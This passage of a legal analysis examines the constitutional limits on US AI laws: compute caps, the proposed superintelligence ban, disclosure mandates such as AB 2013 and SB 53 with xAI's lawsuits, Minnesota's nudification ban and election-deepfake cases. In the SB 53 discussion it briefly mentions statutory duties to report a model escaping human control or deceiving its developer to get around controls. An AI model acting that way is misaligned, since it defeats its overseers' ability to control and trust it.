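Other parts of the Constitution limit these laws even if the First Amendment does not. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal laws or laws that affect speech. A compute threshold is clear to any engineer, but a ban on "dangerous" models that doesn't define the term would invite a challenge.

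Due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Lin held that Anthropic should have received both before the blacklisting. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor risk for a model-approval law if Congress specifies when a developer's entitlement begins. A company waiting for its first approval has a weaker claim than one whose product is already on sale, as Fable was. In a real emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later, as inspectors do when they destroy spoiled food.

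State laws can also be challenged under the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on this ground, among others. A developer could argue that one state's ban on publishing model weights is in effect a national ban, because nobody can publish a file in only the other 49 states.

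The argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows. Almost all of the pork came from other states, and farmers there had to change their barns or give up the California market, but the Court refused to strike down the law merely because most of its effects were outside California. A state rule for models offered to the state's own residents would probably be upheld for the same reason. A rule about training in Texas by a company with no customers in the regulating state would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

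### The proposed superintelligence ban and "right to compute" laws

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than any of the sample laws. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

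If the First Amendment does not cover training and weights, Congress could probably enact most of these measures. It has broad power over interstate commerce, and under rational-basis review it may act on a plausible fear. The definitions would be most open to challenge, especially if violations were crimes. Nobody has built a superintelligent system that a court could compare with the statute, so the list of precursor traits would have to be precise enough for developers to know exactly where to stop.

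If they are covered, courts would probably treat the parts of the bill differently. A temporary pause on the largest training runs resembles the compute cap and could survive intermediate scrutiny, and *TikTok* supports Congress's right to rely on predictions. The ban on superintelligence targets what a system can do rather than what it says, and it would leave people with all the models they now use. The precursor list, however, could cover some of those models. According to the title of a Reason article, the bill "would criminalize today's AI". If that is right, the law would take away tools that millions of people use to write and find information, and the Missouri sign case would become a serious obstacle. Congress could reduce that risk by defining each precursor trait with a test that current public models do not meet.

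Some states are moving to limit such restrictions. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) says that state restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a court considers training to be speech. A Montana city's compute cap would therefore have to meet a test that a federal cap could avoid.

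Laws like Montana's cannot block an act of Congress, because valid federal law overrides state law. They also do not firmly bind the legislature that passed them, which can repeal or amend them like any ordinary statute. If Montana later made it a crime to train a model above a certain size, the Act's wording would leave room for the state to argue that such training was no longer "for lawful purposes" and so was not protected. A court would probably resist a reading that lets the state escape the test so easily.

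## Can developers be made to disclose and report?

A disclosure law lets a developer build and release what it likes, as long as it tells the public or the government certain things about its work. California chose this approach after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Disclosure avoids most of the objections to compute caps and licences, but an order to publish a statement regulates speech whether or not model weights are speech. A developer can therefore have a clearer First Amendment claim against a disclosure duty than against a much heavier restriction.

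A duty to test is different because testing is conduct and doesn't require the developer to express anything. If a state requires developers to check whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus, for example, running the check is like crash-testing a car. The speech question arises when the state also orders the developer to write up the result, and it becomes harder when the write-up must include an opinion about how dangerous the model is.

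### The tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak. A law that requires a particular statement dictates the content of speech, so courts start from strict scrutiny. They apply less strict tests to commercial speech, which at its core means advertising and other offers to do business.

Courts judge most rules on commercial speech under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.

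The most lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to mention the costs, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about what it sells. Under *Zauderer*, the required information must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to the government's interest, and the duty must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most of the disclosure laws they review under this test.

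Since 2018 fewer laws have qualified for the lenient *Zauderer* test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about free or low-cost abortions from the state. The Court reasoned that abortion is a controversial topic, though it said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radiation exposure. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. A few judges would also limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading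 advertising. Scientists also disagree about the risk from advanced AI, so a law that required a fixed warning about it might fail the lenient test.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, most of them plain facts such as the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information. Two require the developer to explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the law covers models released since 2022 and exempts those used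 only for cybersecurity, aircraft operations or national defence.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law forced it to speak, discriminated by content and viewpoint, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI during the case. To get one, xAI had to show it was likely to win.

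On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. He reasons, in extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, may want to know whether a model learned from medical data. xAI had argued that the state's real aim was to root out supposedly biased data and so influence what Grok says. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute was aimed at steering a model's answers.

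He then chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Even under *Central Hudson*, he thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now. "High-level summary" is not very clear alone, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its complaint.

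California's victory was limited. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", and that later evidence might show the summaries to be less useful, or the law broader, than they seemed. Requiring less detail in the summaries better protects xAI's trade secrets but makes it harder for the state to show that consumers benefit. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might name a dataset and its collection dates, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

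### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that Bernal's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Its main argument is that commercial speech covers only offers to do business, and that a company publishing a summary against its will is making no offer. It adds that it has no economic motive to publish.

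Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, responds in an opposing brief that no drug company wants to list side effects either. It compares the summaries to ingredient labels and notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

The appeal depends heavily on how the judges read *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon had required drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency, and the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic facts about particular products being sold. The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. xAI says *Stolfi* concerned reports to the government, whereas AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information to the public. But the Oregon agency published whatever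 was not a trade secret, so the distinction seems weak.

xAI also argues that *Zauderer* is only for misleading advertising. The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in the 2019 phone case, which gives California a good argument for a more lenient test than the one Bernal used.

On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's order. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. The Supreme Court may also intervene, because the drug manufacturers have asked it to review *Stolfi*, and xAI has filed a brief in that case. On June 22, the justices asked the federal government for its views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) describes this step as relatively rare and a sign of interest.

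Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten safety-disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would probably threaten them much less. Even a complete win for California would leave some of those laws open to challenge, because they require developers to assess risks as well as describe data.

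### Facts about a business and opinions about harm

The Ninth Circuit has been much less willing to let states demand assessments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalization, using categories the state had chosen. The court accepted that a company's terms of service and existing moderation policies might be commercial speech, but it applied strict scrutiny to the part of the reports that would have revealed the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

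In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a California law on children's privacy and safety online. The law required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It objected that the state was making companies give opinions about harmful content and enlisting them to restrict it.

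Both cases involved opinions about other people's speech, so California could have argued that they had little to do with product safety. That argument became harder to make on November 9, 2026, when a divided Ninth Circuit panel applied a similar distinction to climate reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy. These were facts about the company, and the majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

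The panel blocked two other duties. One would have made companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which the majority considered too remote from a company's own business to count as commercial speech. The other would have made companies describe the financial risks they faced from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a company would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The majority saw these as value-laden judgments on a political dispute. It applied strict scrutiny and held that California could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

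The ruling is preliminary, and more judges may review it. For now it helps California against xAI, because a description of training data resembles a report of a company's own emissions. It is more troubling for laws about catastrophic AI risk, which often require predictions about what other people will do with a model.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act, duty by duty

California's SB 53 (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack largely by itself, or escaping human control. New York's RAISE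 Act, as amended, imposes similar requirements from January 2027.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who receives it | Fact or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework: how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and secures its weights | Public | Both |
| Basic release report: release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Public | Fact |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for a new model | Public | Both |
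| Report of a critical safety incident | State agency | Mostly fact |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from a developer's own internal use of its models | State agency | Mostly judgment |

California would defend the requirement to publish safety frameworks by citing the passage in *X Corp.* about existing policies. The state does not set the danger thresholds or write any of the text, and a developer may add that it thinks the concern is overblown. The framework is also more like a product warning than the climate-risk reports were, because it describes the dangers of the company's own product, while those reports concerned outside events that might hurt the company.

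A developer has good grounds to object to SB 53, which makes a company write a framework even if it has no existing policy to publish. To set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the company must predict what terrorists or hackers might do with its model, and the climate panel was wary of reports about third parties. SB 53's disclosures are also less closely connected to a purchase than AB 2013's. Switching to a more careful company's chatbot doesn't protect a customer from a virus that someone designs with a rival model. Business customers and investors may still care about the disclosures, because a disaster could lead to lawsuits or a shutdown.

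A court could easily uphold some parts of the framework and not others. Who approves a release and whether outsiders test the model are facts about how the company operates. An explanation of how much catastrophic risk the company will accept is closer to the judgments in the climate case, where the disclosure requirement failed.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass casualties would surely be a compelling interest, but California would have to explain why voluntary publication is not enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite a safety framework that xAI published on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. The framework helps California by suggesting that the burden is small, but it helps challengers by suggesting that companies will publish without being legally required to. California could answer that a company may drop a voluntary promise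 as soon as a competitor gets ahead. It would also want evidence, comparable to the emissions studies, that mandatory publication changes what developers do.

The climate panel's other alternative was direct regulation. Applied here, it would have the strange result of encouraging California to order developers to take precautions, as SB 1047 would have done, rather than asking them to describe the ones they take.

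SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they do. A court would probably treat the ban on misleading statements much like a ban on false advertising. The law's separate ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, even though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban could apply to an executive's essay on AI policy, which is not advertising, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals on First Amendment grounds.

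**Release reports.** The basic facts in these reports, which resemble the short list in a16z's federal plan, are about as safe as any compelled disclosure can be. The summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend because they can mix measurements with opinions. That a model answered 60 of 100 virology questions correctly is a measurement, like an emissions figure, while the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is an opinion. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie disclosures to products. A state could therefore require the test results and make the conclusion optional, although readers who cannot interpret the results would then learn less.

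**Incident reports.** SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The reports are mostly about past events in the company's own systems, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, so the duty to file them should be fairly secure under *Stolfi* and the climate ruling. The duty to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls is the least secure, because it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment.

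**Confidential risk reports.** SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, but confidentiality gives a reporting duty only limited protection from a First Amendment challenge. The child-safety reports in *NetChoice* were also confidential, and the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment still applied. It relied on a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors. California had promised to keep the names private, but it had demanded them from every charity and had little evidence that it used them in investigations.

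The summaries of internal use that large developers must normally file every three months look like the requirement in SB 53 most open to challenge. Developers have to make predictions in them, and the summaries may concern models that no customer can buy, so they are hard to describe as information about a transaction. But California would have a better argument on tailoring than it had for climate risk, because officials have few other ways to learn about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, and a private summary burdens the company less than a public one. xAI's argument about *Stolfi* would also help the state here, since it depends on the premise that reports to the government deserve more lenient treatment than public statements. The state could strengthen its position by asking for test results and logs, and by showing that officials act on what they receive.

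New York may find it easier than California to defend almost the same law in court. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied *Zauderer* to uphold a requirement that manufacturers label products containing mercury, even though the requirement was meant to protect the environment rather than correct misleading advertising. Under that precedent, New York would not have to show that a safety disclosure prevents deception. It would still have to persuade the court that a developer's account of catastrophic risk is factual and uncontroversial.

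## Do bans on particular uses of AI survive First Amendment challenge?

Legislators can ban harmful uses of AI, as a16z and Andrew Ng recommend, instead of regulating models or requiring developers to write reports about them. Rozenshtein told congressional staff in 2024 that rules on end use raise no novel constitutional problems, but some raise the long-established problem of regulating speech by its content. A ban on using AI to make fake nude photographs is content-based because it applies only to pictures that show a particular thing, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. Such a ban can be harder to defend than a rule on development, such as a cap on training compute, which applies regardless of what the model later produces.

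### Uses that consist of conduct

Many rules on uses of AI avoid this problem because they apply to conduct. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 case about expert advice to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court asked whether the conduct that triggered the law consisted of communicating a message. If an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and rejects everyone over 50, the ranking is text, but the employer breaks the law by rejecting the applicants. In its 2006 decision on law schools and military recruiters, the Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" and still be a law about conduct.

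The same reasoning covers a bank that refuses loans because of an AI-generated credit score. A rule requiring a person to approve each target before an armed drone fires does not restrict anything anyone wants to say or hear. Courts would probably apply rational-basis review to all these rules, and laws nearly always survive it.

Colorado's algorithmic-discrimination law was a conduct rule that still led to a free-speech suit. The 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Developers also had to publish a statement on how they managed that risk. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, arguing that Colorado was forcing it to make Grok conform to the state's views on discrimination. The statute exempted uses meant to increase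 diversity or redress past discrimination, which helped xAI argue that the state was favoring one viewpoint. The Justice Department intervened to support xAI. In May the legislature replaced the statute with a narrower one, and no court ruled on the First Amendment claim.

xAI's claim was weakest for the decisions the law mainly covered. A landlord who turns away Black tenants because of a software score is not expressing an idea. xAI's argument was stronger against the requirement to publish a statement, which raises the same compelled-speech questions as SB 53. It was also stronger against any duty that would lead a developer to rewrite a general chatbot's opinions.

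### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's HF 1606 is the most important test so far of a ban on using AI to make a particular kind of content. It forbids anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture, which means altering or generating the picture so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person. According to the legal scholar Kosseff (2026) in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 from the company, rather than the user, each time it allows someone to access, download or use such a service.

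Legislators had strong reasons to act. Three women testified that a man they had all trusted had nudified photographs of them and dozens of others. The Minnesota Attorney General's press release *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days after xAI launched a new editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1.

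xAI sued on July 27. It accepted that the state may protect people from fake nude images made without their consent, but objected that the law covers much more than that. State law defines intimate parts to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, without limiting "breast" to women. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* describes one of xAI's examples, a picture of two well-known governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The company also pointed to shirtless men, people in swimwear and a politician drawn as a bare-chested strongman. The statute has no exception for consent, so it would even cover a woman who asks Grok to edit her own photograph.

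The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered these examples in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It argued that a swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to show that much of himself, while a man photographed in a suit has not. It said that a consenting adult who wants a nude photograph can take one, and that a satirist can draw the strongman or make him in Photoshop, because the law exempts tools that depend on a human creator's skill and judgment. It also argued that the law doesn't cover satire, because nobody would believe it.

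The answer about swimmers explains why a legislature might want to protect more than nudity, but not why the person's consent should make no difference. The argument about satire is also weaker than it seems, because viewers may know that two governors never wrestled and still find the bodies realistic, and the statute's test is whether the bodies look realistic. A "parody" label might help, but a company becomes liable when its service makes the image, before the user can add one.

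### A rule about a tool or about pictures?

Minnesota's main legal argument was that HF 1606 regulates a tool rather than anyone's message. On this view, requiring companies to remove a feature is like Congress's ban on programs that unlock DVDs. The state relied on *Corley*, *Defense Distributed*, and a 2024 appeals court decision that compared selling decryption tools to selling lock picks to people who break into bookstores.

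An important limit of the comparison is that the DVD program did the same thing to every disc, whatever film was on it, while a violation of HF 1606 by Grok depends on what a picture shows. The harm also comes from what the picture appears to reveal about a real person. A court could easily decide that the state has banned a kind of picture by banning the means of making it, much as a tax on ink burdens newspapers.

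Minnesota also argued that xAI had no speech of its own at stake and could not assert its users' rights, because the company forbids users to nudify real people and has sued one for doing so. The argument has some force for users who want fake pornography of their classmates, since xAI says it opposes them too. It has much less force for someone who wants the sumo picture, because that user and xAI want the same thing.

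If a court finds the law content-based, Minnesota can point out that HF 1606 covers much unprotected material, including obscenity. But the state overreached when it cited *State v. Casillas* (2020) to show that "revenge porn" is also unprotected. In that case the Minnesota Supreme Court treated private sexual images as protected speech and upheld a ban on spreading them without consent because the ban was narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest test. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, took a similar approach in a 2014 case about a picture that combined a real girl's face with an adult's body. It upheld the conviction under strict scrutiny rather than treating the picture as automatically unprotected. Both decisions suggest that a well-drafted law against sexual deepfakes can survive strict scrutiny.

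Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the legislature ignored clear guidance in *Casillas*. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February but opposed the final one, saying it did not balance free speech against remedies for the people harmed.

xAI also argued that less restrictive laws already exist. Minnesota bans the distribution of sexual deepfakes, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes platforms remove intimate images posted without consent. The state replied that relying on those laws is like putting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. Someone has to find the image before anyone can remove it, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. That is a good reason for regulating the service as well as its users. It does not explain why the law has to cover swimwear.

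### How the courts have ruled so far

No court has yet explained whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank first refused to stop the law from taking effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he gave xAI's delay as the reason. The company had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the bill and three days before the law took effect.

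The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18 supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban, but it took no position on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

On September 4 Frank refused a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm (harm that a later win in court could not undo) and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. He called the constitutional issues complex and said he would address them when ruling on the state's motion to dismiss. A few days later he refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller (2026), *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

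The Eighth Circuit disagreed and put the law on hold during the appeal on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), relaying a CBS report, says the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges deciding whether to suspend a law during an appeal usually consider the challenger's chance of winning, so the order is mildly encouraging for xAI. The appeals judges may also have thought that Frank judged the company's delay too harshly.

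xAI still has to meet the requirements of *Moody* if it wants the whole law struck down. Minnesota argued that a few "highly particularized" examples about politicians cannot outweigh all the lawful applications. It contrasted them with xAI's own figures for 2026, which include more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child-exploitation cases. But those figures do not settle the comparison either. They show that people misuse Grok on a large scale, while *Moody* asks how many of the images that HF 1606 forbids are ones the state may not forbid. Neither side seems to have counted those.

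### What did the company have to know?

HF 1606 also imposes strict liability, so a company can owe the penalty even if it did not know about an image, forbade users to make it and tried to stop them. Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can punish an AI company.

The leading case is *Smith v. California* (1959), about a bookseller convicted under an obscenity law that applied whether or not he knew what was in the book. The Supreme Court accepted that Los Angeles could ban obscene books, but feared that the law would lead booksellers to stop selling lawful books they had not read. It held that the city needed some proof of what the bookseller knew, but did not decide how much.

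*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied similar reasoning to a speaker's own words. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some suggesting she should die. Colorado convicted him by showing that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove recklessness, meaning he consciously ignored a substantial risk that she would take the messages as threats. This requirement gives lawful speakers a margin for error.

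xAI resembles the bookseller in one respect, since it cannot have employees examine every picture before Grok delivers it. At $500,000 a picture, the cheapest response is to stop people from editing photographs of human beings. xAI told the court that it would have to restrict Grok's editing features, and eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that it had done so in Minnesota before the September ruling. If those restrictions also stopped people from making lawful pictures, the law had the effect that worried the Court in *Smith*.

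The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can run an automatic filter on every image, whereas a bookseller in 1959 had no machine that could check every book in the shop. Minnesota emphasised this in its reply, arguing that xAI evidently knows how to identify and count illegal uses of Grok, so it cannot "play the proverbial ostrich" about the natural consequences of its own technology. The state added that the law needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and that xAI had admitted it could disable the feature selectively.

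This reply mostly argues that xAI was reckless. If xAI was reckless, Minnesota could win a case against it under a law that required recklessness, so the state did not need strict liability. The statute as written treats a careful company whose filter misses one image in ten million the same as a careless company. HF 1606 is a civil law, while *Smith* and *Counterman* were criminal cases, but that difference doesn't help the state much. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court relied on *Smith* when it limited civil damages for libel, because a large enough award can silence people as effectively as a fine.

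The state's best answer to these cases is its argument that Grok's editing feature is a product, not speech. Manufacturers often owe damages for defective products without proof of fault, and *Smith* does not concern that kind of liability. The dispute over state of mind therefore depends partly on the earlier question of whether Minnesota has regulated a tool or a kind of picture.

### Two election-deepfake cases

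Laws against fake videos of politicians face the same problem more severely, because courts protect political speech more strongly than any other kind. Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", has challenged such laws in both California and Minnesota. In July 2024 he published a video, labelled as a parody, with an AI-generated voice that made Vice President Kamala Harris appear to ridicule herself. Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was a parody.

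California's AB 2839 banned realistic fake audio or video of a candidate that was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of election, as well as fakes likely to undermine confidence in an election's result. Anyone who received such material could sue. Satire was legal only with a disclaimer that met the state's formatting rules. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

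Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by topic, viewpoint and speaker. It singled out elections, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than it gave people like Kohls. California compared the law to the rules on defamation and fraud, but Mendez pointed out that it required less than either. A victim of fraud must have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 applied to material that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm. He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but held that California had not used the least restrictive means and that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

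The same month, Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez based that ruling on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so it is not a precedent about free speech.

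Minnesota's election law is better drafted than California's in some ways. It makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the sender means to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law can cover flattering fakes, since they can also influence a result, so it avoids the most obvious viewpoint problem in California's law. It also has a state-of-mind requirement, but a weak one. A person is guilty if they "reasonably should know" that the video is fake, which is a negligence standard, while *Counterman* required recklessness for threats. A politician who breaks the law can also lose a nomination or an elected office.

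Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had shared Musk's post, asked for a preliminary injunction and lost. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The two plaintiffs lost for different reasons, according to extracts from the opinion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Kohls lacked standing because the law had not injured him in a way a court could fix. His videos carry a parody label, so no reasonable person would mistake them for real and the statute does not apply to them. He argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence that it had deterred anyone, and people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

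Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The judges said this delay was enough to refuse a preliminary injunction, but left the trial court free to consider a permanent one.

Mendez decided whether California's law was constitutional, while the Eighth Circuit decided only who could sue and how quickly they had to act, so the two results don't show a disagreement about deepfakes. The Eighth Circuit's decision does limit Minnesota's law a little, since the state would now have difficulty prosecuting anyone over a clearly labelled parody. The court has since denied rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024). A judge dismissed part of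 X Corp.'s suit in December 2025, and the First Amendment claim is still pending but on hold, according to FindLaw.

When a court reaches the merits, Minnesota will need evidence that ordinary rebuttal cannot undo the effect of a deepfake. To supply that evidence, the state first filed a declaration from a misinformation expert, who had used ChatGPT to help write it. The judge excluded the declaration, which cited an academic article that does not exist.

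A commentator in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) thought the government would have a good argument if it limited its ban to deepfakes used for fraud. A ban on lies about how to vote also looks promising. In 2018, while striking down a different Minnesota election law, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law against faking an election official's voice to announce the wrong polling day would fit that description, but it would not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

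### Rules that protect minors

States have more freedom when they restrict what children can see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Such a law looks content-based, and in 2004 the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law against posting similar material where minors could reach it. This time six justices applied intermediate scrutiny. They reasoned that minors have no right to see the material, that a state may therefore require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

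*Paxton* should help a state defend a law that requires age checks for an AI service built to produce pornography. A general chatbot is a harder case, because sexual material may be a tiny part of what it produces, and checking every user's age would burden adults who want other things, such as help with their taxes. The state could reduce that burden by requiring the check only when a user turns on a sexual mode.

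The decision gives much less support to a law that forbids companies to offer AI companions to minors. Most of what a companion says to a teenager, about homework, loneliness or a favourite band, is not obscene even by the standard for children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. Courts would probably also strike down a companion ban defined by what the chatbot talks about. A state would be on firmer legal ground regulating features that work the same way whatever the topic, such as messages that urge a user not to log off, though companies would argue that those messages are also speech.

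*Paxton* cannot justify HF 1606 either, because Minnesota's law restricts what adults can make, even though it protects the people in the pictures, many of them children. An age check like the one upheld in *Paxton* would not stop an adult from nudifying a picture of a neighbour.

### A narrower nudification ban

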